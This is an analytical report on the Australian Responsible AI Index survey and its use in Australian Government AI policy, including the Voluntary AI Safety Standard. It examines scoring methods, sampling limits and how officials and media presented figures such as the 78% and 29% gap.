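# The Australian Responsible AI Index in Australian Government AI Policy

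## What the Index measures and how government first used it

The Australian Responsible AI Index is a survey of how far organisations in Australia have put responsible AI into practice. Fifth Quadrant, a market research firm, asks executives which responsible AI practices their organisations have adopted. These are steps to keep AI systems safe, fair and open to challenge, such as checking training data for bias or naming a person who answers for the organisation's use of AI. Fifth Quadrant turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for each organisation and publishes the average. It has produced four editions, for 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The Australian Government sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions, but its officials were already citing the Index in advice to their minister in early 2023.

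### Origins, sponsors and owners

Catriona Wallace, who headed the consultancy Ethical AI Advisory in 2021, conceived the Index and developed it with Fifth Quadrant. Ethical AI Advisory launched the first edition with Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches ethics and accountability in AI systems. The insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra sponsored that edition, which covered 416 organisations and found a mean score of 62. IAG sponsored the 2022 edition with the toll-road operator Transurban, according to the announcement of 4 May 2023, Fifth Quadrant's *2022 Responsible AI Index* (2023). The fieldwork took place in late 2022 but the edition was released in 2023, so documents sometimes date it to 2023.

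The Index first received public money for its 2024 edition. By September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department) was sponsoring it through the National AI Centre, the government body that promotes business use of AI and publishes guidance on adopting it. The Department leads on AI policy for industry and wrote Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary code that the Index has included questions on since 2021. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, coordinated the Centre in 2023 (CSIRO, *New report to help business implement responsible AI*, 2023). On its website, the Department now describes the Centre's job as helping organisations understand AI, apply responsible practices and find local expertise.

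The Index is a private survey that began three years before the government started funding it, and sponsorship did not give the government ownership. The acknowledgements in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) assign the intellectual property to Fifth Quadrant and Wallace jointly, although the last page names only Fifth Quadrant. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Full report* (2025) again names both. Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science until May 2025, wrote in his release *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that the National AI Centre had "commissioned" the 2024 edition, a stronger word than the report's own "sponsored". A reader of the release could mistake the Index for a government survey.

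### The 2024 sample

Fifth Quadrant ran the 2024 survey online between 11 March and 22 April 2024, using a specialist panel of business respondents. The 413 respondents had significant influence over their organisation's AI strategy, and included chief information officers, general managers and heads of analytics. Every organisation had at least 20 employees and was either using AI (334) or introducing it.

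These conditions exclude organisations with fewer than 20 staff, which make up most Australian businesses, and organisations that do not use AI, including any that considered the risks and decided to wait. Large organisations are heavily represented in the sample, with 113 respondents from organisations with 1,000 or more employees, compared with 76 from those with 20 to 99. Mean scores across the four size bands ranged from 39 to 47, and Fifth Quadrant found that larger organisations had made the most progress. The national average would therefore probably be lower if the sample matched the real mix of business sizes.

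Most respondents were also reporting on work they directed themselves, and the published method includes no check of their answers against documents, systems or the accounts of other staff. The survey did not ask the employees and customers affected by that work. It still has uses, since an executive is a sensible person to ask whether a governance committee exists. However, the headlines about "Australian organisations" describe only organisations of a certain size that had already committed to AI, and they rely on the accounts of the people in charge of it.

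### How the 2024 score works

The questionnaire listed 38 responsible AI practices. A practice that the organisation had implemented earned 2 points, one that it planned to implement in the next 12 months earned 1, and anything else earned 0. Fifth Quadrant sorted the practices into five dimensions of unequal size and rescaled each dimension to a maximum of 20, so that the total runs to 100. For a dimension with N practices, of which an organisation has implemented I and plans P more, the formula is:

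dimension score = 20 × (2I + P) ÷ 2N

The rescaling gives practices different weights. Accountability and oversight contains 12 practices, so each adds about 1.7 points to the total, while explainability and contestability contains five, each worth 4 points. Setting up a way for the public to seek redress therefore counts for more than twice as much as assigning a clear role for responsible AI. This difference results from the number of practices under each heading, and Fifth Quadrant does not argue that one practice matters more than the other.

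The mean score in 2024 was 44. Because the formula only adds and rescales points, we can use the published averages to split that mean into points for implemented practices and points for planned ones, as the table shows. We calculated the implemented points from the average number of practices implemented in each dimension, and the planned points from the percentage of respondents who planned each practice.

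| Dimension | Practices | Average number implemented | Points from implemented practices | Points from planned practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | 12 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Safety and resilience | 9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Explainability and contestability | 5 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 38 | 11.9 | 32.5 | 10.8 |

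The two totals add up to 43.3, which is within rounding of the published 44. About a quarter of the mean score is credit for plans. The average organisation had put in place about 12 of the 38 practices, which alone would have given it a score of about 32.

Half marks for a planned practice are generous, although there is a case for giving plans some credit, since an organisation that has scheduled a bias review differs from one that has never thought of it. Fifth Quadrant divides organisations into four segments by score: Emerging (0 to 24), Developing (25 to 49), Implementing (50 to 69) and Leading (70 and above). An organisation that planned all 38 practices but had implemented none would score exactly 50 and be classed as Implementing, a segment whose members had implemented 16 practices on average. Saying that a practice is planned is also the easiest answer to give in a 15-minute online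 survey and the hardest to disprove.

### The brief of March 2023

The government's use of the Index began before any of this scoring existed. On 17 March 2023, officials in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent Husic a short brief, *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), about the coming release of the 2022 edition. The Department later released the brief under freedom of information law. It mostly concerned publicity, including Gradient Institute's plans to launch the report in early April and pitch an exclusive interview to the *Australian Financial Review*, and it noted that the minister might like to contribute comments.

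In one paragraph of the brief, officials went well beyond publicity. They described the Index as a chance to "benchmark the success of our policies and initiatives", gave the Responsible AI Network as their example, and committed to using the report from then on "as a measure of success" for existing and new initiatives. They marked the brief "Routine" and "For Information only", and did not ask the minister for a decision.

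Husic and the National AI Centre had launched the Network the day before, on 16 March, to help Australian companies use and create AI ethically and safely. According to CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023), it would bring businesses together in a community of practice and give them guidance, tools and learning modules in six areas: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. Nine "knowledge partners" would supply the expertise: the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association, the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, CSIRO's data science arm Data61, Standards Australia, the Ethics Centre, Gradient Institute, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, and the Tech Council of Australia.

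Gradient Institute was thus both a partner in the programme and the body launching the proposed measure for it. IAG, which sponsored the 2022 edition, had founded Gradient Institute and was also sponsoring the institute. The overlap grew in 2024, when the National AI Centre, which had established the Network, began to sponsor the Index. These links are not evidence that anyone distorted a result, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but they do mean that the Index was never an independent audit of the Network.

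### What the minister's summary left out

Officials attached an embargoed draft of the 2022 report, still containing notes to staff at IAG and Transurban about which case studies to use, together with an infographic. The draft ended with a table of five observations. The brief repeated four of them almost word for word:

- overall performance had changed little since 2021, and was higher where the chief executive led the AI strategy;
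- more organisations had an AI strategy covering the whole enterprise;
- awareness of the AI Ethics Principles had risen;
- organisations with more mature practices were likely to gain a competitive advantage.

The missing observation was a "significant gap" between how organisations perceived their AI systems and what they had done to develop them responsibly. In the infographic, 84% of respondents agreed that they could show and explain how their algorithms worked, but only 26% had developed materials to explain them. Similarly, 85% agreed that their leadership could be held accountable for the impact of AI, but only 23% had engaged that leadership on responsible AI.

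The summary also omitted a decline. Fifth Quadrant asked about 13 actions in both years, and fewer organisations reported taking each one in 2022 than in 2021. The share that had hired technical consultants fell from 34% to 24%, the share that had consulted specialists in ethical AI fell from 33% to 24%, and the share that had reviewed databases for potential bias fell from 30% to 23%. By our calculation, the average organisation had taken 3.8 of the 13 actions in 2021 and 3.0 in 2022. The draft called this concerning, but the brief does not mention it and pairs the finding of "little change" with the encouraging news about awareness.

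The minister had the full draft, which showed the decline. The summary may have omitted it because the brief was meant to prepare him for a friendly media opportunity. But the same officials were proposing the Index as a test of policy, and the summary left out the results most useful for such a test, those on what organisations actually did. Wallace was blunter in Fifth Quadrant's announcement of the edition, calling the results "disappointingly flat". The announcement reported that the share of organisations in the top segment had fallen from 8% to 3%.

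### Why the plan was hard to carry out

The old scoring method explains how the overall score held steady while all 13 actions declined. In Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022*, three-quarters of the score came from respondents' own ratings of their organisation's performance, from 0 to 10, on 16 statements, such as having a leadership team "clearly accountable for the impact of AI systems". The remaining quarter came from the count of 13 actions, which Fifth Quadrant included to correct for respondents who overrated themselves.

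The actions carried too little weight to correct the self-ratings much. The mean score rose slightly, from 61.6 in 2021 to 62.1 in 2022. If the published weights applied directly, the actions contributed about 7 points in 2021 and just under 6 in 2022, so the self-ratings must have risen by about 2 points, more than offsetting the fall (again our calculation). Executives were doing less but rating themselves more highly. If officials had begun to judge the Network by the mean score, they would mainly have been tracking how executives rated their own performance.

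The 2022 edition's one merit as a baseline was its timing. Fieldwork ended on 9 November 2022, four months before the Network's launch, so a later edition using the same method could have allowed a comparison of results before and after the launch. For the 2024 edition, however, Fifth Quadrant dropped the self-ratings from the score, expanded the list of practices from 13 to 38 and added the credit for plans. It warned that most of the 2024 data "cannot be tracked to previous years". The report does not explain the redesign, though the 2022 results suggest an obvious reason, and the new score measures conduct better than the old one did.

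A change in how the Index measures practice broke its time series. The fall from 62 to 44 reflects that change and does not show whether practice got worse. The labels are not comparable either, because "Developing" meant a score of 65 to 79 in 2022 and means 25 to 49 in 2024.

A few individual practices can still be compared across the break. Fifth Quadrant reported one increase since 2022 in each of three dimensions, of between 11 and 13 percentage points. One was in the share of organisations that had developed materials explaining how an AI system reaches its decisions, which rose from 26% in 2022 to 39% in 2024. Part of that rise could come from the sample, because the 2022 survey included organisations that only intended to adopt AI within a year, about 11% of respondents, and the 2024 survey did not. But even if none of those organisations had developed such materials, excluding them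 would raise the 2022 figure only to about 29%. The rest of the increase may well be real, although the 2024 questionnaire was longer and asked the question differently.

The 2024 report does not show whether the Network contributed to this result, because it does not break down scores by participation in the Network. The population of AI users had also changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the 2022 fieldwork ended, and by the spring of 2024 generative AI was the most widely used type of AI in the sample. Among organisations already using AI, 69% had been doing so for three years or less. With so many newcomers, the average could fall even if every established user improved, or rise for reasons unrelated to a government programme.

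### Later official uses

The Index comes closest to the promised evaluation in its findings on the AI Ethics Principles. In the 2024 edition, 67% of respondents knew of the principles, and Fifth Quadrant concluded that the Department's efforts to promote them "are having a significant impact". This conclusion favours the sponsor, and the figures do little to support it. Awareness had risen from 57% in 2021 to 70% in 2022, so the 2024 figure was slightly lower than the previous one, although the change in the sample rules out a firm comparison.

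No comparable claim about the Network itself has come to light. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' current page about the programme lists seven pillars, with design added to the original six, and ten knowledge partners, with the Governance Institute as the new one. The page includes the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index in a list of resources for business, alongside webinars and an events calendar, but does not cite any Index result as evidence of what the Network has achieved. Officials may have made that assessment in internal papers or in the Department's annual reporting.

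The government has instead come to promote the Index to businesses. On the government's business website, *Discover your responsible AI maturity* presents the 2025 edition as proof that small, well-targeted practices bring benefits, and directs readers to an online self-assessment tool that Fifth Quadrant built and the National AI Centre sponsored. For regular tracking, the Centre has since turned to a different survey, also run by Fifth Quadrant. The Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026) draws on this monthly survey of at least 400 owners and decision-makers in small and medium businesses, which the Centre did commission.

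## The September 2024 figures and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard

On 5 September 2024, the Australian Government released two documents on AI safety, and Husic used the 2024 Index to explain why businesses needed them. The first was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard (the Voluntary Standard), which contains ten guardrails. These are requirements for developing or using AI safely, such as testing a system before using it, but following them is voluntary. The second was a proposals paper on making similar guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings, which was open for comment until 4 October.

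Husic's media release *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024) announced both documents without mentioning the Index. He publicised the Index in a second release on the same day. That release contains the figures 78% and 29%, which became the best-known results of the 2024 edition, although Husic misinterpreted the 29% figure.

### What the Voluntary Standard asks of organisations

According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), Australian organisations took inconsistent approaches to AI and were confused about what safe use required. The standard's ten guardrails were meant to give them one consistent practice. The table pairs each guardrail with the closest practice in the 2024 Index and shows the share of organisations that had implemented that practice. We chose the pairings, and the match is loosest for guardrail 8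 because checking a supplier's claims is only one part of sharing information with suppliers.

| Guardrail | Closest practice in the 2024 Index | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up accountability, including an owner for AI, a strategy and training | Designated roles for responsible use of AI | 27% |
| 2. Identify and manage risks | Safety risk assessments | 37% |
| 3. Protect systems and govern the quality and origin of data | Processes to trace the lineage of training data | 27% |
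| 4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards | Rigorous testing and validation | 31% |
| 5. Make human control or intervention possible | Specific oversight and control measures | 23% |
| 6. Tell end users about AI decisions, interactions and content | Informing end users, including by labelling | 35% |
| 7. Let affected people challenge uses and outcomes | Recourse for members of the public | 30% |
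| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Assessment of vendors' claims on performance | 18% |
| 9. Keep records that let third parties check compliance | Full documentation of AI development | 49% |
| 10. Engage stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness | Inviting stakeholders to give feedback or challenge systems | 31% |

The Department breaks each guardrail into detailed steps. Under guardrail 4, an organisation writes down measurable criteria that a system has to meet, tests the system against them and reports the results. The person accountable for the system then decides whether to release it. One worked example is about EcoRetail, a fictional chain of 15 stores whose supplier proposes facial recognition to catch shoplifters. With about 300 people in the stores each day, the supplier's accuracy of 99% could mean three wrong identifications daily.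 EcoRetail's staff ask whether the accuracy is the same for everyone and learn that it falls to 95% for some racial groups, and the company decides against the system.

EcoRetail is a typical reader of the Voluntary Standard because it is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system to provide a product or service. The guardrails apply to developers too, but the Department wrote the first version mainly for deployers, after hearing during drafting that they needed guidance most. Most deployers rely on AI that another company built, so the Department added advice on what to agree with suppliers and put into contracts. The 2024 Index suggests this emphasis was sensible. In the survey, 62% of organisations used systems from outside vendors, but only 18% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, the lowest figure for any of the 38 practices.

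The Voluntary Standard creates no new legal duties, although existing privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws still apply to AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources nevertheless wrote that the standard sets "expectations for what future legislation may look like". The first nine guardrails closely match the proposed mandatory ones, according to the department's *Introduction to the standard*. The tenth differs from its mandatory version, which would require conformity assessments to check that an organisation complies with the other guardrails. The record keeping in the Voluntary Standard was partly preparation for those assessments.

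In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic likewise told journalists that the Voluntary Standard gave businesses time to prepare for mandatory guardrails. One journalist there called it the "voluntary mandatory code", an understandable mistake because the Department often tells organisations what they "must" do. Husic's main release added to the confusion by describing the standard as guidance for businesses whose use of AI is high risk, although it covers all organisations. The Department replaced the standard with simpler guidance in October 2025.

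### Where the 78 and 29 per cent came from

In his release on the Index, Husic wrote that 78% of Australian businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, and that they were right in only 29% of cases. Both numbers are averages that Fifth Quadrant calculated for a page of its report headed "The Responsible AI Gap". The published report contains no question about whether executives thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, and nobody checked whether any of them were right.

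Fifth Quadrant asked respondents whether they agreed with eight statements about their organisation, one for each of Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The 78% is the average level of agreement. For each statement, Fifth Quadrant chose one of the 38 practices as an example of applying the principle. The 29% is the average share of organisations that had implemented each of these eight practices.

| Principle | Statement | Agreed | Example of a practice | Implemented |
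|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Our AI brings measurable benefits that outweigh the costs | 77% | Assessed impacts on stakeholders, society and the environment | 26% |
| Human-centred values | Our AI is human-centred at its core | 82% | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% |
| Fairness | We have robust systems to minimise unfair treatment | 69% | Selected suitable fairness metrics | 35% |
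| Privacy and security | Our AI complies with privacy and security regulations | 84% | Reported security-related vulnerabilities | 31% |
| Reliability and safety | Our AI is designed to be safe and not to harm or deceive | 82% | Conducted safety risk assessments | 37% |
| Transparency | We can show and explain how algorithms work | 76% | Publicly reported on the AI's capabilities and limitations | 29% |
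| Contestability | We have a timely process for people to challenge our AI | 73% | Set up recourse for members of the public | 30% |
| Accountability | Our leadership can be held accountable for AI's impact | 79% | Designated roles for responsible use | 27% |

The agreement figures average 77.75%, which rounds to 78%. The practice figures average 29.6%, which would round to 30%, so Fifth Quadrant may have worked from unrounded data. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) has the agreement figures for wellbeing and human-centred values the other way round, but this does not change the average.

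### Why the Minister's claim does not follow

Husic could call 29% of the beliefs correct only if the practices tested whether the statements were true, and most of the eight do not. An organisation can comply with every privacy regulation and have no security vulnerability to report, or report its vulnerabilities promptly while breaking privacy law. A chief executive can be accountable for AI without creating a designated role, and a company can explain its algorithms to customers who ask without publishing a report on the algorithms' limitations.

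The pairing also depended on Fifth Quadrant's judgement. Fifth Quadrant's *business leaders key to responsible AI*, an article about the same results, matches the privacy statement with safety risk assessments (37%) instead of reported vulnerabilities (31%). It matches the transparency statement with materials that explain how AI reaches decisions (39%), a closer fit than public reporting on limitations (29%). But these choices do not create the gap. Replacing four of the eight practices with the most widely adopted alternatives that suit the same principles raises the average only to 34%. The average across all 38 practices is 31%.

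A larger problem is that both figures are averages, not shares of businesses. The average organisation agreed with 6.2 of the eight statements and had implemented 2.4 of the eight practices, which does not mean that 29% of organisations had done what was needed. The share that had implemented all eight practices could be anywhere from zero to 22%, the share that had implemented the least common one.

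Even with a practice that tested its statement perfectly, the two percentages would not show how many of the confident organisations were right. Suppose that 78 organisations out of 100 agree with a statement and 29 have implemented the matching practice:

- At one extreme, all 22 organisations that do not agree are among the 29. Only 7 then both agree and implement, which is 9% of the 78.
- At the other extreme, all 29 agree. They make up 37% of the 78.

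The true share could lie anywhere between 9% and 37%. It would equal 29% only if organisations with and without the practice were equally likely to agree. Those with the practice were probably more likely to agree, because average agreement with the eight statements rose from 72% in the segment with the lowest Index scores to 94% in the highest. The share in this example would therefore probably be above 29%, and Husic's figure would slightly understate how many of the confident organisations had the practice.

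### What the survey does support

The gap between agreement and practice shows only the minimum share of organisations that agreed with a statement without adopting the practice paired with it. If 79% of organisations agreed that their leadership could be held accountable and 27% had designated roles for responsible AI, then at least 52% agreed without having those roles. This minimum holds for every pair of statement and practice, but it matters most where the practice is close to what the statement claims.

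Contestability is the best example of the gap between what organisations claimed and what they had done. At least 43% said they had a timely process for challenging their AI but had not set up recourse for members of the public harmed by it. Some of them may have used AI only internally and given their employees a way to object, but this is unlikely to account for all 43%.

Confidence was also high among organisations that had done very little. Those in the lowest-scoring segment, Emerging, had implemented only four or five of the 38 practices on average. Yet 80% of them said their AI was human-centred at its core, while 11% had assessed its risks and opportunities for human rights. They also rated their capability to design and build responsible AI at 6.8 out of 10, not far below the overall average of 7.4. These results support the claim that opened Husic's release, that businesses consistently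 overestimate their capability, better than the 78% and 29% figures do, though they are still based on executives' own reports.

Husic's release also included a more reliable figure. The AI-using organisations surveyed, all with 20 or more staff, had adopted an average of 12 out of 38 practices. Many of the practices were rare and none had been adopted by half of the organisations, although at least 69% agreed with each of the eight statements of confidence.

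In the Western Independent's *AI accountability in business*, Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, thought that businesses struggled to put high-level principles into practice because they had not yet encountered the detailed steps involved. He said that resources existed but organisations needed to know about them, and he recommended the Voluntary Standard as a way to narrow the gap.

Nuttall's account fits a sample in which two-thirds of organisations knew the AI Ethics Principles and most had used AI for three years or less. But the survey had no question about why organisations had not adopted certain practices, and other explanations are also possible. Executives may agree with flattering statements about work they direct. Some organisations may have judged that a low-risk use of AI, such as sorting internal documents, did not need a public complaints process. Guidance would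 help the organisations Nuttall described more than it would help those that knew the steps and decided against them.

### How the figures spread

Husic made the claim less strongly when he spoke. At the press conference, he said that around 80% of businesses believed they were doing the right thing but less than a third were following best practice, and he credited the Index to the National AI Centre. On ABC radio that morning, he compared "nearly 80 per cent" with "around 30 per cent", as Olbrycht-Palmer reported in *Guardrails* (2024). He did not say either time that 29% of the beliefs were correct, although "best practice" is too strong a term for eight examples.

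Jervis-Bardy went further in *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on 'risky' artificial intelligence*, telling readers of *The Nightly* that "just 29 per cent of businesses" were using AI safely and responsibly and that almost 70% were failing to do so. The survey did not measure whether anyone's AI was safe. Fifth Quadrant is partly responsible for this misreading, because its article called the eight practices "the necessary practices", while its report called them "examples". In November 2024, the Western Independent repeated that only 29% of businesses had implemented the practices.

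Evans (2024) took a sounder approach in the ABC News article *Businesses Use AI Without Disclosure, Prompting Government Action on Mandatory AI Laws*, reporting answers to single questions. He wrote that 34% of organisations had not informed stakeholders such as employees and customers about their use of AI and had no plans to. A further 20% planned to but had not yet done so, which means more than half had not informed stakeholders.

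### Whether the Voluntary Standard relied on the Index

The Voluntary Standard does not cite the Index. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists 16 sources for the Standard, including international standards on managing AI, Australian privacy guidance, a Federal Court judgment and a McKinsey report on the economic value of automation. Neither the Index nor Fifth Quadrant appears in that list, the main text or the notes. The acknowledgements name Gradient Institute, which launched the first edition of the Index, but for contributing expertise to the Standard.

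Officials may have known the Index results while they were drafting the Voluntary Standard, because Fifth Quadrant finished its fieldwork in April 2024 and the Standard's cover is dated August. But the evidence they gave that the Standard was needed came from consultation. On the government's side, it was Husic who connected the two publications, in his release on the Index and his remarks to journalists.

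Fifth Quadrant ended the 2024 report with a section promoting the Voluntary Standard, which the sponsor of the Index had helped to produce. In it, Fifth Quadrant promised five benefits of adoption, including greater trust and a competitive advantage. The survey could not have tested any of them, because the Voluntary Standard came out more than four months after the fieldwork ended.

Fifth Quadrant took responses about ISO/IEC 42001 as a sign that organisations were ready for the Voluntary Standard, which draws on that international standard for managing AI. Of the respondents who had heard of ISO/IEC 42001, 66% intended to implement it in every business function that used AI. They made up about 45% of the whole sample, and had stated only an intention.

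## The 2025 Index and the Guidance for AI Adoption

The 2025 edition was the first that could show whether organisations had taken up the Voluntary Standard. Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 executives online between 2 April and 5 May 2025, about seven months after the Standard came out, and published the results on 26 August. Participants had to meet the same conditions as in 2024.

For Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), the firm rebuilt the questionnaire around the Standard. It kept the five dimensions and the scoring rule, lengthened the list of practices from 38 to 45, and assigned each practice to one of the ten guardrails. All 38 earlier practices survive, some with slightly different wording. The seven new ones, with the share of organisations that had implemented each, are:

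- mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions (37%);
- a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions (36%);
- work with diverse external stakeholders to identify AI risks (34%);
- processes for ongoing monitoring and testing (33%);
- structured records of AI use (32%);
- cybersecurity frameworks tailored to AI (29%);
- disclosure of the sources of models, datasets or algorithms (29%).

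### Why a one-point fall shows little

The mean score was 43, one point below 2024. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, judging by the segment averages, so chance alone could produce a difference of two or three points between samples of this size. The longer list of practices also changed the weights. A practice under explainability and contestability was worth 4 points in 2024 and 3.3 in 2025, because that dimension grew from five practices to six.

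The 38 practices common to both editions allow a fairer comparison. The average organisation had implemented 12.0 of them in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. Some practices changed more. The share of organisations using tools to reduce bias rose from 28% to 39%, while the share telling employees, customers and other stakeholders about AI use fell from 46% to 41%.

Fifth Quadrant put more emphasis on the top segment, Leading, which grew from 8% of organisations (33 respondents) to 12% (50 respondents). This is about the largest change that chance would ordinarily produce. The segment below it, Implementing, shrank from 28% to 23%. Together, the two segments made up 36% of the sample in 2024 and 35% in 2025, so the share of organisations scoring 50 or more did not grow.

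Results for smaller groups were even less stable. In its executive summary, Fifth Quadrant called it a "fundamental finding" that experience and scale lead to maturity, citing average scores of 54 for organisations with four or more years of AI use and 42 for newer users. In the 2024 edition, the experienced group averaged about 43 and the newer group 45. The experienced group had only 75 organisations, so its 11-point rise in a year is more likely due to a change in who answered the survey than to anything those organisations did.

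### The gap on human oversight

The best-known result of the 2025 edition is about human oversight. Fifth Quadrant asked executives to rate their organisation's performance from 0 to 10 on 13 statements based on the guardrails, and counted a rating of 8 or more as high confidence. For human oversight, 58% were highly confident, but only 23% had implemented the practice Fifth Quadrant chose for comparison. The firm's launch post, Fifth Quadrant (2025), describes the 23% as having "fully implemented" human oversight.

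The 23% figure is for the narrower of two oversight practices in the questionnaire, specific controls "to reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature" of an AI system. An organisation whose AI neither learns in use nor acts on its own may not need such controls. The statement that executives rated was about human control or intervention when a system makes errors. It corresponds more closely to the new practice on human intervention, which Fifth Quadrant had added to match the Standard and which 37% had implemented. Comparing the statement with that practice reduces the gap from 35 points to 21.

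The choice matters because Fifth Quadrant ranked the guardrails by the size of their gaps and named human oversight and testing as the worst. The table compares the gaps Fifth Quadrant published with the differences between its own percentages. Where Fifth Quadrant used two statements and two practices, the last column compares the two averages.

| Guardrail | Highly confident | Implemented | Published gap | Gap from the percentages |
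|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 58% | 23% | 35 | 35 |
| Testing and monitoring | 54%, 56% | 34%, 31% | 33 | 22.5 |
| Accountability and governance | 51%, 50% | 25%, 24% | 27 | 26 |
| Contestability | 57% | 30% | 27 | 27 |
| Data governance | 59% | 30% | 25 | 29 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 48%, 54% | 34%, 24% | 23 | 22 |
| Risk management | 51% | 30% | 21 | 21 |
| Transparency | 54% | 41% | 13 | 13 |
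| Compliance | 52%, 52% | 49%, 36% | 10 | 9.5 |

The published figure for testing appears to be an error for 23, and the figure for data governance is four points too low. With these corrected and human oversight measured by the practice that matches it more closely, data governance has the largest gap, and human oversight and risk management have equal gaps. The gap for contestability would also have dropped to 21 points if Fifth Quadrant had used the new practice of a formal process for challenging decisions instead of recourse for the public.

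A 21-point gap still means that at least 21% of organisations were highly confident about human control but had no mechanism for people to intervene. In the sample, 37% used AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, so at least 14% used agents without controls designed for autonomous or self-learning AI.

### Whether standards drive maturity

A third of respondents (33%) said their organisation had the Voluntary Standard in place. This is high for a document published seven months earlier, and the other answers suggest many used "in place" loosely. The Standard's first guardrail calls for organisations to name an owner for AI, yet only 25% had designated roles for responsible AI. At least 8% of the sample therefore claimed to have the Standard in place without having such roles. About ten of the 70 organisations in the lowest segment, where no organisation scored above 24 out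 of 100, also claimed to have it in place.

Fifth Quadrant headed this part of the report "How are standards driving RAI [responsible AI] maturity?" The main evidence that standards drive maturity is that 64% of Leading organisations had adopted the Voluntary Standard, against 14% of Emerging ones. But size may also explain the link, because 46% of Leading organisations had 1,000 or more employees, and a large organisation with a legal team and a governance committee is likely to adopt both a standard and many individual practices. The link is also partly built into the score, since organisations earn points for monitoring industry standards, reviewing global frameworks and developing guidelines.

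Fifth Quadrant also found that 95% of organisations with any AI standard or guideline, including their own, had an AI strategy, compared with 83% of those with no standard or guideline. The 83% figure is based on only 26 respondents, so its plausible range is about 65% to 93%. Even a firm difference would not show whether the strategy or the standard came first, since drawing up a strategy may lead an organisation to choose a standard.

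The evidence on business benefits is weaker. Among organisations with standards, 84% of Leading ones said the standards had increased efficiency and reduced risk, compared with 26% of Emerging ones. Fifth Quadrant's executive summary described such results as "demonstrating standard's effectiveness". Only organisations with standards answered the question, so their results cannot be compared with those of organisations without them. Leading respondents also gave more favourable answers to nearly every question, including those about their own capability.

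Comparing the two editions is a better test. No organisation could have had the Voluntary Standard in the first edition, and a third said they had it in the second, but the average number of common practices barely changed. The Index therefore shows no sign of an overall improvement that the Standard could explain. The Standard may still have had an effect, because the share of AI users with less than four years' experience rose from 69% to 79%, and an influx of beginners could have hidden progress elsewhere.

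### How officials promoted the results

In 2024, Husic had used the Index to warn businesses that they overestimated how responsibly they used AI. The National AI Centre's announcement of the new edition, *Australia's national benchmark for responsible AI adoption is now available* (2025), was more positive, and said that organisations "at the forefront of AI" were benefiting from responsible AI. *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, on the government's business website, did not mention the gap between confidence and practice. It described responsible AI as "no longer just a compliance issue" but a strategic advantage, and listed productivity, customer trust, lower risk and competitiveness as results of even small steps.

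The survey does not support the claim about productivity. Fifth Quadrant asked what outcomes *AI* had achieved, and 30% of respondents said it had fully achieved better productivity and use of resources. The firm's press release, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), changed this to improved efficiency "through responsible AI". An organisation could have reported better productivity because a chatbot saved its staff time, whether or not anyone had checked the chatbot for bias.

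Fifth Quadrant asked executives directly about responsible AI and competitiveness. Of those surveyed, 31% thought a responsible approach gave them a significant advantage over competitors, and 52% thought it gave them a slight one. These are opinions, and the survey has no sales or market data to check them against. It also did not test the effect of small steps, and it included no businesses with fewer than 20 employees, although the website addressed its advice to smaller organisations.

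### The self-assessment tool

Fifth Quadrant released its online self-assessment tool with the 2025 edition. An organisation answers questions based on the Index and receives a score, a comparison with others of its size and industry, and advice on what to improve. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* later reported the results of nearly 250 organisations that had chosen to use the tool. The firm called their mean score of 44 "a fair reading of the national picture" because the survey had produced 43.

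Similar averages can hide very different samples, as they do here:

| | 2025 survey | Self-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 43 | 44 |
| Emerging segment | 17% | 31% |
| Leading segment | 12% | 21% |
| Engaged leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Set up a governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Set up recourse for the public | 30% | 21% |
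| Controls for autonomous or self-learning AI | 23% | 17% |
| Self-rated capability, out of 10 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

The tool attracted more organisations at both extremes than the survey did. Fifth Quadrant concluded that organisations in the survey documented their systems well but neglected governance, while those using the tool had committees and strategies but lacked controls on systems already in use. The lowest-scoring dimension was accountability in the survey and fairness in the tool.

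People who seek a self-assessment may already doubt their organisation's practice, which would explain the lower self-ratings, or they may want to show off a strong programme. Neither group is representative of the country. The figure for autonomous AI is the most useful result because it is low in both samples despite their differences.

### What the Guidance for AI Adoption asks for

On 21 October 2025, the government reduced its ten guardrails to six practices, eight weeks after the release of an Index built around the guardrails. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) sets out the practices and, like the guardrails, is voluntary. The table lists the first actions it recommends for each practice and the guardrails that the practice mainly incorporates.

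| Essential practice | First actions | Main guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Make a senior leader responsible for AI and write an AI policy | 1 |
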